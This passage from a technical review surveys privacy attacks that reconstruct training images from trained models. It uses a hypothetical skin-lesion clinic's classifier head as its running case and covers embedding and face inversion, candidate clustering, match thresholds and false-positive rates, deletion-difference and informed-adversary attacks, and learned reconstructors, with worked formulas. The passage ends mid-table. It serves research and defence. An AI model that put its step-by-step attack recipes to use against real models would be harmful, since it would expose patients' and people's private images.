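Other decoders receive the patch vectors. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (Drexlin, Hense and Dippel, 2026) used all 256 and found that adding four register vectors improved the result a little. A decoder with only the four registers recovered some colour and texture but lost most objects and the layout. *Dino Forcing Flow Models* (2026) took two image generators that normally predict DINOv2 features during generation and gave them the features of a real image instead. *The Domain Is a Residue* (2026) compares a decoder that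 uses the last layer of a small DINOv3 model with others that use the sum of 23 layers of a large one.

| Input to the decoder | Backbone | PSNR (dB) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One summary vector | DINOv2 | 12.6 | Gui and colleagues |
| One register vector | DINOv2 | 12.9 | Gui and colleagues |
| Features of a real image, fed to a generator | DINOv2 | 14.3 and 16.9 | *Dino Forcing Flow Models* |
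| 256 patch vectors | DINOv2 | 19.5 | Drexlin and colleagues |
| 256 patch vectors | DINOv3 | 20.3 | Drexlin and colleagues |
| Patch vectors and four registers | DINOv3 | 20.5 | Drexlin and colleagues |
| Last layer, small model | DINOv3 | 19.5 | *The Domain Is a Residue* |
| Sum of 23 layers, large model | DINOv3 | 26.8 and 29.1 | *The Domain Is a Residue* |

The test images differ between studies, so small gaps in the table mean little. The large gap between one vector and a full grid is easier to explain, because a grid of 256 vectors with 768 numbers each contains 196,608 numbers, as many as a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. Good reconstructions from patch grids are a concern for anyone who shares such grids, as in split inference, but they don't show that an attacker could do as well with the single vector used by the clinic's head.

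The low PSNR for a single vector confirms that the layout is mostly lost, but it is weak evidence of whether a person would recognise the subject. A sharp dog in the wrong place scores lower than no dog at all. Based on the colour spread used to normalise images for these backbones, a plain rectangle in ImageNet's average colour would score roughly 13 dB, slightly more than the decoder.

A vector of 768 numbers can hold much more of the layout than DINOv2 normally puts there. When Gui and colleagues let the part of DINOv2 that produces the summary vector adapt to the decoder, the score rose to 14.94 dB. It reached 19.64 dB with an encoder that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. The attacker can't use this extra capacity because the clinic has already computed its embeddings with the unmodified backbone.

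### Faces

Face-recognition systems also turn each photograph into an embedding, usually of 128 or 512 numbers, and treat two photographs as showing the same person if their embeddings are close enough. These embeddings are probably easier to invert than those of general photographs, because every output has to be a face and the backbone is designed to preserve identity.

*Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning* (2020) is an early study that used approximate vectors, much like those an attack on a head would produce. Its attack estimates a face vector from a protected template and passes it to an existing decoder. In many cases the resulting face was close enough to unlock the person's account, even with the system set to accept only 0.1% of impostors.

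In *IdDecoder*, Le and Carlsson (2023) combined a trained decoder with a search. A small network, the mapper, translates the embedding into a code for StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces. The search then refines the code to bring the generated face's embedding closer to the target. Their attacker can submit pictures to the recognition system and read the embeddings, but doesn't know the system's weights. FaceNet, one of the systems they attacked, compresses 76,800 pixel values into 128 numbers, but they still obtained realistic faces that both people and the system recognised as the right person.

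A partial vector may be enough to reconstruct a face. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), the attacker has only some of the embedding's values and sets the rest to zero. With less than 30% of the values, one version of the attack still produced faces that fooled a recognition system 32.5% of the time. An older method based on a different kind of generator did worse, and began to produce much the same standard face for different people when half the values were missing.

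### What a convincing picture proves

That standard face shows how a generator fills in what the embedding doesn't determine. The picture stays sharp, so its quality doesn't show that information is missing. Gui and colleagues report a similar effect on general photographs for an earlier generator, RCG. As a group, its reconstructions closely resembled real photographs, with a Fréchet inception distance of 3.20 (lower is better), but they matched their particular originals poorly, with a PSNR of only 9.31 dB.

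Even a search without a trained generator can invent detail. Fort and Whitaker also used their method on CLIP embeddings of written descriptions, such as a volcanic eruption in Iceland, and obtained detailed scenes. There was no original photograph, so the detail came from what CLIP had learned about volcanoes. In four runs with the same description, the plume and landscape stayed broadly consistent, but lighting, perspective and small details varied. An attacker could roughly check a reconstruction by inverting the same vector several times and distrusting whatever changes. Details that stay the same could still reflect a bias in the backbone or the generator.

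A close match in embedding space doesn't prove that two images look alike either. *FeatInv* (2025) uses a diffusion decoder to produce images whose features match those of an original, but explicitly does not aim for a precise reconstruction. Le and Carlsson used *IdDecoder* to generate faces that looked like someone else but that the recognition system accepted as the original person. They found these faces by looking for ones that one recognition system accepted and another rejected. A better test of an inverted photograph is therefore to compare it with the original using a different backbone from the one used in the search.

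The reconstruction can also contain the attacker's own data. In a handwritten-digit experiment from *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026), the attack produced a weighted mixture of images the attacker already had. When about 8 bits of information leaked about each hidden image, most reconstructions showed the wrong digit. At 30 bits, all six examples showed the right one, although none of the attacker's images was close to the original.

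A sharp picture of a clinic patient's lesion is therefore weak evidence that its border or colour matches the real one. But an inexact picture can still do harm. *TrustCLIP* notes that many defences measure privacy by how accurately another classifier can identify people or their attributes, and that a diffusion model can produce revealing images even when that accuracy is low.

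## Telling true reconstructions from false ones

Someone attacking the clinic has 25,000 to 50,000 candidates and no training set to compare them with. They need a way to pick a few dozen worth inverting, and then some reason to believe the resulting pictures show real patients' lesions.

### Clustering the candidates

Oz and colleagues noticed that candidates whose inverted images look like training images tend to lie close together. This is likely because every run starts from new random vectors. When many searches move toward the same training embedding, their candidates cluster around it, while searches that stall end at scattered points.

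They tested the idea on 25,000 candidates from a head trained on DINO embeddings of food, using agglomerative clustering:

1. Treat each candidate as a cluster of its own.
2. Merge the two clusters whose members have the highest average cosine similarity, and repeat until 1,000 clusters remain.
3. Keep the 45 largest clusters, which held between 100 and 8,000 candidates each.
4. Average the candidates in each of these clusters and invert the 45 averages.

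Inverting cluster averages takes 22.5 hours at 30 minutes per inversion, instead of 17 months. Oz and colleagues show inverted averages beside training photographs whose embeddings fell in the same clusters, and judge the method very good at finding reconstructions.

Averaging also improves the vectors. Suppose 100 candidates of equal length each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a training embedding, and their errors are independent. The errors mostly cancel, and the average has a similarity of 0.99. If the lengths differ, a candidate that is ten times as long as another counts ten times as much. Oz and colleagues considered an average that ignores length but could not find working code for it. Scaling every candidate to length 1 before averaging would be a simple substitute.

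Errors that the candidates share don't cancel. If many searches end at the same blend of two training embeddings, they also form a tight cluster, so a tight cluster could be a false solution. If 25,000 candidates were split evenly over 100 training embeddings, each cluster would have 250, so the cluster of 8,000 probably contains something else, perhaps blends or leftover candidates that the procedure had to assign to some cluster.

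The attacker also has to choose the number of clusters. Testing many values on embeddings would have required too many inversions, so Oz and colleagues ran the test on pixels instead. They took 50,000 candidates from a network trained on 500 images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. For each number of clusters, they kept the 150 largest clusters and counted how many of their averages had a structural similarity above 0.4 with a training image in the same cluster.

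The number of good reconstructions was highest with 3,294 clusters, but any number of clusters above a fairly low minimum gave many. With too many clusters, the 150 largest became less likely to correspond to training images. With 50,000, each candidate would have its own cluster and the choice of 150 would be random. Cluster averages also did better than the single candidate nearest to each average. An attacker couldn't find the best number of clusters without the training images, but the wide range that worked suggests that a rough guess is good enough for pixels. It is unknown whether the same is true for embeddings.

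### What counts as a match

Even a researcher who has the training set needs a rule for deciding whether a reconstruction matches a training example. Buzaglo and colleagues use a structural similarity threshold of 0.4, which they describe as a rule of thumb. When they sorted reconstructions by score, almost all of those above 0.4 looked like the training image, but so did some below it. They call the question of how to decide on a match in general an open one.

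Oz and colleagues calibrated the cosine similarity threshold of 0.75 against a rule of thumb for structural similarity, using CIFAR-10 pixels. They did not recalibrate it for embeddings and acknowledge that it is unclear how well cosine similarity reflects visual quality.

The same cosine similarity can mean different things in different sets of vectors. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) cites a finding that the average similarity between vectors approaches 1 when their mean is far from zero, and is 0 when their mean is zero, whatever the shape of the data. Raw image embeddings often have a mean far from zero. *Mind the Gap* (2022) compared all pairs among 5,000 embeddings in each of three models and found average similarities of 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51.

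Medical images are more alike than everyday photographs, and their embeddings lie closer together. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, scaled embeddings to length 1, averaged them, and measured the length R of the average. Because R² equals the average cosine similarity over all pairs, their measurements for CLIP give the following values:

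| Images | R | Average cosine similarity (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 0.691 | 0.48 |
| Food | 0.810 | 0.66 |
| Skin lesions | 0.920 | 0.85 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.970 | 0.94 |

Two random skin lesions would typically pass a similarity threshold of 0.75 on raw CLIP embeddings. Subtracting the average embedding removes this problem. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) found that doing so reduced the average similarity between everyday photographs to zero. Oz and colleagues standardise their embeddings, so 0.75 is a much stricter test in their experiments than on raw ones.

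Yet an average of zero over all pairs still allows high similarity within a class. Suppose four lesions have these centred embeddings, in which the first number mostly reflects the class and the other two reflect individual details:

- Suspicious: (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1)
- Harmless: (−3, −1, 0) and (−3, 0, −1)

The four vectors add up to zero. The two suspicious lesions share no individual detail, but their cosine similarity is 9/10 = 0.9. The vector (1, 0, 0), which encodes only the class, has a similarity of 0.95 with both. An attacker who produced it would appear to have recovered two patients' embeddings.

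Different photographs of the same subject can also score as highly similar. *DreamBooth* (2022), which introduced a method for teaching an image generator to depict a particular object or pet, found that real photographs of the same subject had an average similarity of 0.774 with a small DINO model and 0.885 with CLIP. At a threshold of 0.75, a typical photograph of a dog would count as a reconstruction of another photograph of that dog. *DreamBooth* also warns that the CLIP measure isn't designed to distinguish different subjects with similar descriptions, such as two yellow clocks.

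A blend of two training embeddings can also pass the test. If the two are perpendicular and equally long, a vector made of two parts of the first and one part of the second has a similarity of 0.89 with the first. An equal blend has a similarity of 0.71 with each and just fails.

The experiments with different head widths and training-set sizes give a rough check on how often candidates match by accident. For three of the five widths, no candidate reached a similarity of 0.75 with any of the 1,000 training embeddings. Some surely would have if centred food embeddings were as alike as those in the four-lesion example. This is only partly reassuring, because candidates from a failed search may be little more than noise. Those from a successful search look more like real food embeddings and are more likely to match the wrong one.

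### True-positive and false-positive rates

In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) argue that the share of successful reconstructions means little without knowing how many would have succeeded by chance. Let Z₁ to Z_N be training examples drawn from some distribution, θ the weights trained on them, and R(θ) the attack's single output. The function ℓ measures the error between two examples, and τ is the largest error that counts as a success.

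- The true-positive rate is the probability that the smallest of the errors ℓ(Zᵢ, R(θ)) is at most τ.
- The false-positive rate is the same probability when a fresh set of N examples from the same distribution replaces the training set in the comparison, while θ stays as it was.

If the two rates are equal, the attack has learned nothing about the particular training set. Maciazek and Allison show how easily this can happen with an attack that ignores the weights and always outputs the same example, Z₀. Let κ be the probability that a random example from the distribution lies within τ of Z₀. One training example misses Z₀ with probability 1 − κ. The examples are independent, so all N miss it with probability (1 − κ)^N, and at least one matches with probability

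1 − (1 − κ)^N.

With κ at 2%, this guess succeeds 18% of the time against 10 training examples, 87% of the time against 100, and almost always against 500. The false-positive rate is the same, because the guess doesn't depend on θ.

Having many candidates creates a similar problem. Suppose each of 25,000 unrelated candidates independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a particular training embedding. The probability that at least one matches is then 1 − 0.9999^25,000, or about 92%. Pairing each training embedding with its best candidate, as Oz and colleagues do, could therefore make a failed attack look successful unless accidental matches are extremely rare.

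Maciazek and Allison split a collection of images in two, find the nearest neighbour in one part for each image in the other, and set τ to the average of these distances. A reconstruction then counts as true only if it is at least as close to a training image as similar images typically are to each other. Maciazek and Allison also recommend adjusting τ until the false-positive rate is 1% and reporting the true-positive rate at that value, which makes attacks easier to compare.

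Oz and colleagues report no false-positive rate for their recovered embeddings or clusters. Maciazek and Allison report one for heads trained on frozen backbones. But their attack, which learns from millions of simulated heads, outputs images directly and measures errors in pixels, so their rate doesn't measure how often a recovered embedding matches by chance.

The missing measurement would take little compute because it requires no inversion. Oz and colleagues could take 100 food photographs that the head never saw, standardise their embeddings with the head's stored average and standard deviation, and count how many have a candidate with a similarity above 0.75. If 73 training photographs had a match and only one or two new ones did, that would be strong evidence of leakage, but if 60 new ones did, the threshold would be too low.

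### Plausible images that match no training example

Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) examined in *Training Data Reconstruction* how far an attacker can trust a reconstruction that looks real. They worked with pixels, and their main attack uses a different method from the KKT equations. It guesses a training set, trains a new classifier on it, and adjusts the guess to bring the new classifier's weights closer to the real ones.

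They attacked a linear classifier and a network with one hidden layer, both trained on two-class tasks from CIFAR-10. They started the search from random noise, from the true training images, or from CIFAR-10 images outside the training set. The table gives the squared distance between the real weights and the weights that the final guess produced.

| Starting point | Linear classifier | One hidden layer | What the search returned |
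|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 | Noise |
| Training images | 0.0014 | 0.0017 | The training images, or close to them |
| Other images | 0.0030 | 0.0064 | The other images |

All the distances are small. For the network with a hidden layer, noise reproduced the weights about 28 times more closely than the images recovered from the true starting point did. An attacker who ranked the results by how closely they reproduced the weights would therefore have chosen the noise, and ranking them by appearance could have led the attacker to choose photographs that were not in the network's training data.

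Runkel and colleagues then tried the KKT attack of Buzaglo and colleagues. When they used its carefully tuned starting spread, it produced some realistic images. Of the five they show, four were among the ten reconstructions closest to real training images. The fifth looked just as convincing, but it ranked 51st and did not resemble its nearest training image. When the search started from photographs outside the training set, most results again resembled the starting images, though one real training image emerged.

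Runkel and colleagues conclude that this uncertainty preserves some privacy. It gives a patient some grounds for denying that a picture is hers, but it may not protect her much, because an attacker who is usually right can do harm without being certain. The five images can't show how often an attacker would be right, because the team chose them to illustrate the problem.

An attacker can also easily avoid the mistake of starting from real photographs. If a search mostly returns its starting point, independent random starts will give scattered results, which clustering should reject. Clustering is less useful against blends and the other false solutions that *No Prior, No Leakage* describes if many searches end at the same false solution. An attacker working with embeddings can't judge by appearance either, because some inversion methods turn almost any vector into a natural-looking picture.

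Adding noise during training can make reconstructions less trustworthy. Differential privacy adds noise so that one person's data changes the distribution of trained models only slightly. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) proves that this limits the probability that a reconstructed example was in the training set, even if the reconstruction closely resembles a possible training example.

### Testing known examples

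An attacker who already has a list of real photographs can test each one for membership instead of judging reconstructions. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) points out in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that an attacker with an effective membership test could in principle reconstruct a whole table of records by checking every possible combination of values. The search becomes infeasible once a record contains about 64 bits of information, because it is then as hard as guessing a 64-bit cryptographic key. Photographs contain far more, so the attacker needs a much shorter list than every possible image.

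The test also needs a very low false-positive rate. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) studies an attacker who has a list of N candidates that includes all n training examples. The probability of at least one false positive is at most N times the test's false-positive rate. In the paper's theorem, N is n²/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of failure, and the false-positive rate has to be around δ²/n². With 100 training examples and a 10% risk, the list has 100,000 candidates and the false-positive rate has to be about one in a million. A rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 false positives.

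*ImpMIA* tests candidates with the same equation that Oz and colleagues use to create them. The attacker computes the gradient gᵢ of the margin for every image in a pool and solves

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ gᵢ

for the multipliers λᵢ alone. Because the images are fixed, the equation is linear. If the pool has fewer images than the network has weights and the gradients are linearly independent, it has at most one exact solution. Training images should get large multipliers and the others small ones.

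In practice the fit is only approximate, so the method includes several safeguards. It discards images that the network misclassifies, since training images are usually classified correctly. It divides the weights into blocks of about 150,000, solves for the multipliers in each block, and favours images whose multipliers are consistently high. An image outside the training set may get a large multiplier in one block by chance, but is unlikely to get one in most blocks.

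The main experiments used ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained on 25,000 images. The attacker had a pool of 80,000 images that included the training set, but did not know the training settings or the share of training images in the pool. The table gives the percentage of training images each attack identified before its first false alarm. LiRA, the strongest competing attack in this setting, trains many reference networks for comparison.

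| Image collection | *ImpMIA* | LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.41% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.26% | 2.36% |
| CINIC-10 | 2.47% | 0.66% |

On CIFAR-10, 1.41% is about 350 images, or about 350 people if each image shows a different person, all identified without a mistake. The other 98.6% went undetected when no mistakes were allowed. LiRA did better on CINIC-10 when the attacker knew the training settings and the make-up of the pool, identifying 5.03% against 2.28%.

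*ImpMIA* works best when the pool contains much of the training set, because it can't use the gradients of missing images to explain the weights. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, the share of training images it identified without a false alarm fell from 2.26% with the whole training set in the pool to 0.94% with a tenth of it. Weight decay made little difference to its results, although reconstruction attacks do much worse without it.

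These experiments used complete image networks, not heads on frozen backbones. The equation also holds approximately for the clinic's head, so the method could plausibly work there. But it would be a poor way to check vectors from a reconstruction attack, because the attack's search has already adjusted them to satisfy the equation. A blend of two patients' embeddings can also satisfy it just as well as the originals do.

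An attacker could combine the two methods by using a recovered vector as a search query. They would compute embeddings for a large collection of real lesion photographs, find those closest to the vector, and add them to a pool for *ImpMIA* to test. The test would then apply to photographs that the attack didn't create, and the attacker wouldn't need to turn the vector back into an image. This approach would work only if the patient's photograph were already in a collection the attacker could search.

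## Attacks that compare or simulate trained models

A linear probe resists the KKT attack, but it can still leak training data if the attacker gets a second version trained on the same people except one. Even a single version can leak training data if the attacker trains enough imitations of it to learn how training images affect the weights.

### Two versions that differ by one person

*Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (Gao, Garg and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a simple example in which a model reveals the sum of all its training vectors. One sum may hide the individual vectors fairly well, but someone who has the sums from before and after a deletion can subtract them to get the deleted vector exactly.

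The clinic's head could leak in almost this way, because it includes the average embedding used for standardisation. Let a⁺ be the average over 100 patients and a⁻ the average after one of them leaves. Her embedding is then 100a⁺ − 99a⁻, whatever kind of head the clinic uses. An attacker who doesn't know the number of patients n still learns how her embedding differs from a⁻, up to a scale factor, because a⁺ − a⁻ = (F(s) − a⁻)/n. If the clinic keeps the old average to prevent this, it hasn't completely removed her data.

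Retraining the probe without one person also changes how strongly everyone else influences its weights, so subtracting the new weights from the old ones doesn't recover her embedding. Bertran and colleagues found a correction for this.

They start with ridge regression, which fits numerical targets by minimising the squared error plus a penalty λ‖β‖² on the weights β. Let X be a table with one training vector per row, Y the list of targets, and C = XᵀX + λI, where I is the identity matrix. The best weights β⁺ satisfy

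Cβ⁺ = XᵀY.

After the deletion of a person with vector x and target y, the new weights β⁻ satisfy

(C − xxᵀ)β⁻ = XᵀY − yx.

Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − x · β⁻)x.

Bertran and colleagues derive the same relationship from the Sherman–Morrison formula, which describes how a matrix's inverse changes when a product such as xxᵀ is added or subtracted. The right-hand side is the deleted vector multiplied by the new model's error on her target. The attacker removes this factor using the bias, which a linear model treats as an extra feature that equals 1 for everyone. Dividing the result by its last entry therefore restores the correct scale.

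Suppose three patients have one feature each, with values 0, 1 and 2, and targets of 1, 2 and 6. With the constant added, their vectors are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). If λ is zero, the best weights for all three are β⁺ = (2.5, 0.5). Without the third patient they are β⁻ = (1, 1). The attack then takes three steps:

1. Subtract the weights: β⁺ − β⁻ = (1.5, −0.5).
2. Multiply by C, whose rows are (5, 3) and (3, 3), to get (6, 3).
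3. Divide by the last entry, 3, to get (2, 1), which is the deleted patient's vector.

The attacker also learns her target. The new model predicts 3 for her, and the last entry in step 2 shows that this is 3 too low, so her target was 6.

The size of the model's error cancels in step 3. A patient whom the model predicts fairly well is therefore as exposed as one whom it predicts badly, unless the error is zero or too small to survive rounding.

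### Estimating C from public data

The attacker doesn't have the training set, so Bertran and colleagues estimate C from public data with the same distribution and ignore λ. In the example, public data with feature values 0, 1, 1 and 2 give a matrix with rows (6, 4) and (4, 4). Step 2 then gives (7, 4), and step 3 gives a feature value of 1.75 instead of 2. The public sample can differ in size from the training set, because multiplying every entry of C by the same number doesn't change the result of the division. The attacker would need to know the size of the training set to recover the target as well.

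This estimate works best when there are many more training examples than features. A clinic with 100 photographs and 768-number embeddings has fewer examples than features. Its embeddings don't vary at all in most directions, while a large public sample would vary in nearly all of them, so the public estimate could be badly wrong. The difference between the weights, β⁺ − β⁻, could still reveal information about the deleted example by itself. If λ is very small, the equations imply that this difference is nearly proportional to the part of the deleted vector that no weighted sum of the other 99 can reproduce.

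For a model on top of a fixed embedding function F, the same steps recover the deleted person's embedding x̂, which the attacker then inverts. The constant feature determines the length of x̂, so the attacker can search for an input s that minimises ‖x̂ − F(s)‖ instead of matching only the direction.

Classifiers trained with the logistic loss have no exact formula of this kind. Bertran and colleagues instead use Newton's method, which approximates the loss near its minimum by a quadratic function. It gives

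nH(β⁺ − β⁻) ≈ −∇ℓ(x, y),

where n is the number of training examples, H is a matrix describing the average curvature of the loss, and ∇ℓ(x, y) is the gradient of the deleted example's loss at β⁺. The attacker estimates H from public data. In logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the gradient is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of label 1. It is again a multiple of x, so dividing by the last entry works as before.

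With more than two classes, the attacker can also learn the label from the gradient. The gradient for the weights of class j is (pⱼ − 1)x if j is the correct class and pⱼx otherwise. Only the correct class has a negative multiplier, so the attacker can identify it from the sign of the entry for the constant feature.

### Tests on images

Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (grayscale images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They divided each dataset into a private part for training and a public part for the attacker. They then deleted each private image in turn, retrained the model and tried to reconstruct the deleted image. They did this for a linear classifier on raw pixels and for two linear models on 4,096 random Fourier features, one trained with squared error and the other with cross-entropy, the usual loss for multiclass classification.

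The team compared the attack with two simple baselines. "Avg" always outputs the average public image. "MaxDiff" outputs the public image whose predictions change most between the two versions of the model. The attack's output had higher cosine similarity to the deleted image than either baseline's on all three datasets and all three models. The advantage was clearest on CIFAR-10. Different digits on a plain background resemble one another, which probably makes Avg a stronger baseline on MNIST.

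The models were not especially accurate on CIFAR-10, classifying 39.5% to 50.4% of test images correctly. On MNIST, they classified 91.6% to 96.4% correctly. The attack also worked on models trained without a penalty on the weights.

Faulty deletion can't explain these results, because Bertran and colleagues retrained every model from scratch without the deleted image. Only the old model contained any trace of the image, so comparing the two models isolated it. Ordinary membership inference would have revealed little of this risk, since LiRA with 64 reference models did hardly better than random guessing on linear models trained on census data.

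Wen and colleagues describe Updates-Leak, an older attack on pairs of models that needs only the models' outputs. It trains many imitation models to learn how an update changes those outputs. Bertran and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 imitation models, and its reconstructions were less similar to the original data than those from their own attack. But the results are only roughly comparable, because Updates-Leak had less access to the models and its two models differed by a single training step instead of a full retraining.

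The attack on deletions has two further limits. If the clinic deletes several people before retraining, the calculation gives a weighted sum of their vectors, which an attacker can't separate with one pair of single-output probes. The attack also depends on retraining reaching a predictable solution. A linear model with a suitable penalty has only one best set of weights, but a head with a hidden layer can end up with very different weights from different random starts. All the models in these tests had only one trained layer.

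### An attacker who knows everyone else

An attacker with only one version of the model can also isolate one person's data if they already have everyone else's. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) calls this attacker an informed adversary. The paper acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume an attacker has this much data, but a defence that stops this attacker will also stop weaker ones.

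The attack is exact for linear and logistic regression with a bias. When training has reached the minimum, the gradients of all the examples and the penalty add up to zero. The attacker computes the known gradients, and the unknown person's gradient must be the amount needed to bring the sum to zero.

In the three-patient example, suppose the attacker has β⁺ = (2.5, 0.5) and the first two patients' data. The model predicts 0.5 and 3 for them, so its errors are −0.5 and 1. Their contributions add up to −0.5 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 0.5). The third patient has to contribute (−1, −0.5), and dividing by the last entry gives (2, 1), her exact vector. The attacker doesn't need a second model or an estimate of C. As Balle and colleagues point out, the attack works whether or not the model overfits its training data.

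Neural networks have no such formula, so Balle and colleagues train another network, the reconstructor, to perform the attack. For each of thousands of images, they add that image alone to the known data, train an imitation model on the result, and record its weights. The reconstructor learns from these pairs of images and weights to turn a model's weights into the image that was added. The attacker then feeds it the weights of the real model.

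To judge the results, the team calculated the distance between the target and the closest image available to the attacker. A reconstruction closer to the target than that image must contain information from the model. The table gives the average squared pixel error, so lower is better.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
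| Attacker sees only the model's output scores | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Model uses ReLU units | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker doesn't know the initial weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack still worked on CIFAR-10 when the training set contained 50,000 other images. It failed without the initial weights, even when Balle and colleagues trained 500 imitation models with different starting weights for each of 10,000 digits. An attacker might know the initial weights if the developer fine-tuned a public model or published code with a fixed random seed. ReLU units also made the attack harder. They suspect this is because the target image left more than 60% of a ReLU network's weights unchanged during training.

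### Learning to turn head weights into images

Maciazek and Allison removed the two least realistic assumptions. Their attacker knows none of the training examples and doesn't know the head's initial weights. They do know how the head was trained, how many images it was trained on and what kind of images those were, and they have a large collection of similar images. The attack has four steps:

1. Draw a small training set of N images from the collection, compute their embeddings with the public backbone, and train a head on them from a random start.
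2. Repeat this 2.56 million times, saving each head's weights together with its training images.
3. Train a reconstructor that takes a head's weights and a class label and outputs an image of that class.
4. Feed the weights of the real head into the reconstructor.

Each imitation head trains quickly because the embeddings can be computed in advance. Training the reconstructor takes up to 72 hours on a consumer graphics card. The attack never explicitly estimates an embedding, so it doesn't need the slow inversion step. The reconstructor learns how weights relate to embeddings and what the images usually look like.

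In step 3, the loss depends mostly on the error for the training image closest to the output. If a class has two training images and the output's errors against them are 0.05 and 0.10, the loss is about 0.0503. The reconstructor can therefore succeed by recovering either image and gains little by blending them.

Maciazek and Allison attacked heads trained on digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset. The digit and CIFAR-10 heads were linear probes with ten outputs, a kind of head that resists the KKT attack when there are many training examples. Of these, the heads with ten training images trained for only 32 or 48 passes, compared with 10,000 for the heads that Oz and colleagues attacked. The face heads had four hidden units and learned to recognise one person, who appeared in a tenth of the training images.

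The table gives the true-positive rate when the false-positive rate is 1%. An attack that ignored the weights would score 1%.

| Images | N = 10 | N = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| CelebA faces | 38.5% | 4.3% |

With the looser threshold based on nearest neighbours, the true-positive rates for N = 10 rise to 63.6%, 38.8% and 44.1%, with false-positive rates of 1.8%, 6.3% and 0.3%. All the false-positive rates are approximate, because Maciazek and Allison estimated them by feeding the reconstructor random numbers with the same statistics as real weights rather than using other trained heads.

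A short calculation helps explain the sharp drop between 10 and 40 images. Suppose a ten-class probe starts with all its weights at zero, so that it gives each class a probability of 0.1. With one training image per class, the first training step moves the weights for class j in the direction

xⱼ − (average of all ten embeddings).

These weights are almost a direct copy of one embedding. With 40 images, four per class, the first step instead moves them towards the average embedding of the class's four images, minus the overall average. The reconstructor then has much less information about any one image and tends to output a typical member of the class. Later steps complicate this, but Maciazek and Allison found no significant difference between heads trained for one pass (a single step for these heads) and heads trained for 512 passes.

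Similarly, *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito et al., 2025) found that the vulnerability of fine-tuned networks to membership inference falls as a power law in the number of examples per class.

The calculation also suggests that this attack can succeed without knowing the initial weights because, if they are small, they add only a little noise to the copied embedding. Maciazek and Allison drew the initial weights of their digit and CIFAR-10 heads from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.002. A larger standard deviation weakened the attack, but one large enough to stop it completely also made the classifiers much less accurate. The default settings of the software library PyTorch give a standard deviation of about 0.016 for a layer with 1,280 inputs, like their CIFAR-10 head, so many real heads may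 be somewhat harder to attack.

The attack still worked after several other changes. With ten training images and the looser threshold, its true-positive rate was 36.2% on CIFAR-10 heads trained with Adam, though the false-positive rate rose to 11.1%. When the attacker practised on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, the rates were 17.1% and 4.4%. Telling the reconstructor which class to produce mattered more. Without a class label, the true-positive rate rose to 54.3%, but the false-positive rate rose to 28.1%, because the reconstructor kept producing images from only one or two classes.

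### Simulating the whole training run

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, attacked networks in which every layer had been fine-tuned. Their attacker knows the weights at the start and end of training and looks for images that would lead from one to the other:

1. Fill a set of dummy images with random noise and give them labels.
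2. Train a copy of the network on the dummy images, beginning from the real initial weights.
3. Compare the direction in which the copy's weights moved with the direction in which the real weights moved.
4. Adjust the dummy images to bring the two directions closer together, with a small penalty for images that aren't smooth, and return to step 2.

Runkel and colleagues tried a similar search on simpler classifiers, but when they started from noise, they recovered only noise. Tian and colleagues also started from noise and recovered recognisable images. Network size may explain much of the difference. Tian and colleagues mainly targeted a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, while 20 CIFAR-10 images contain only 61,440 pixel values.

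The average structural similarity between the reconstructions and the originals was 0.31 for a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on 20 images, 0.20 for 50 images and 0.12 for 120. The KKT method of Buzaglo and colleagues scored 0.05 for 20 images and 0.03 for 50 on the same kind of network. Tian and colleagues judge that they recovered most of the training images, including about 80 of the 120, but all three of their averages are below the stricter 0.4 rule of thumb.

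The attacker doesn't need to know the exact training settings. Tian and colleagues guessed the batch size, tried several learning rates and kept the one that gave the best match after 50 steps. The attack also worked when they overestimated the number of training images. For a network trained on 40 images, a search with 60 dummy images recovered the originals, and the 20 extra ones ended up with little influence on the weights. A search with only 20 dummy images blended several originals together, such as two photographs of frogs.

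The main practical limit is memory, because the attacker has to store the whole simulated training run to work out how each dummy image affected the final weights. The clinic's small head would take much less memory to simulate than a ResNet, and the attacker could adjust embeddings instead of pixels. But the attacker would still need the head's initial weights, which are unpublished. If the clinic fine-tuned the whole backbone instead, the initial weights of every layer except the new head would be public.

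### What each attacker has to know

All these attacks need more information than the KKT attack, but they work on models that the KKT attack can't handle. The table lists what each attacker needs besides the model's final weights and architecture.

| Attack | Additional knowledge | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| KKT attack of Oz and colleagues | None | Embeddings near the decision boundary |
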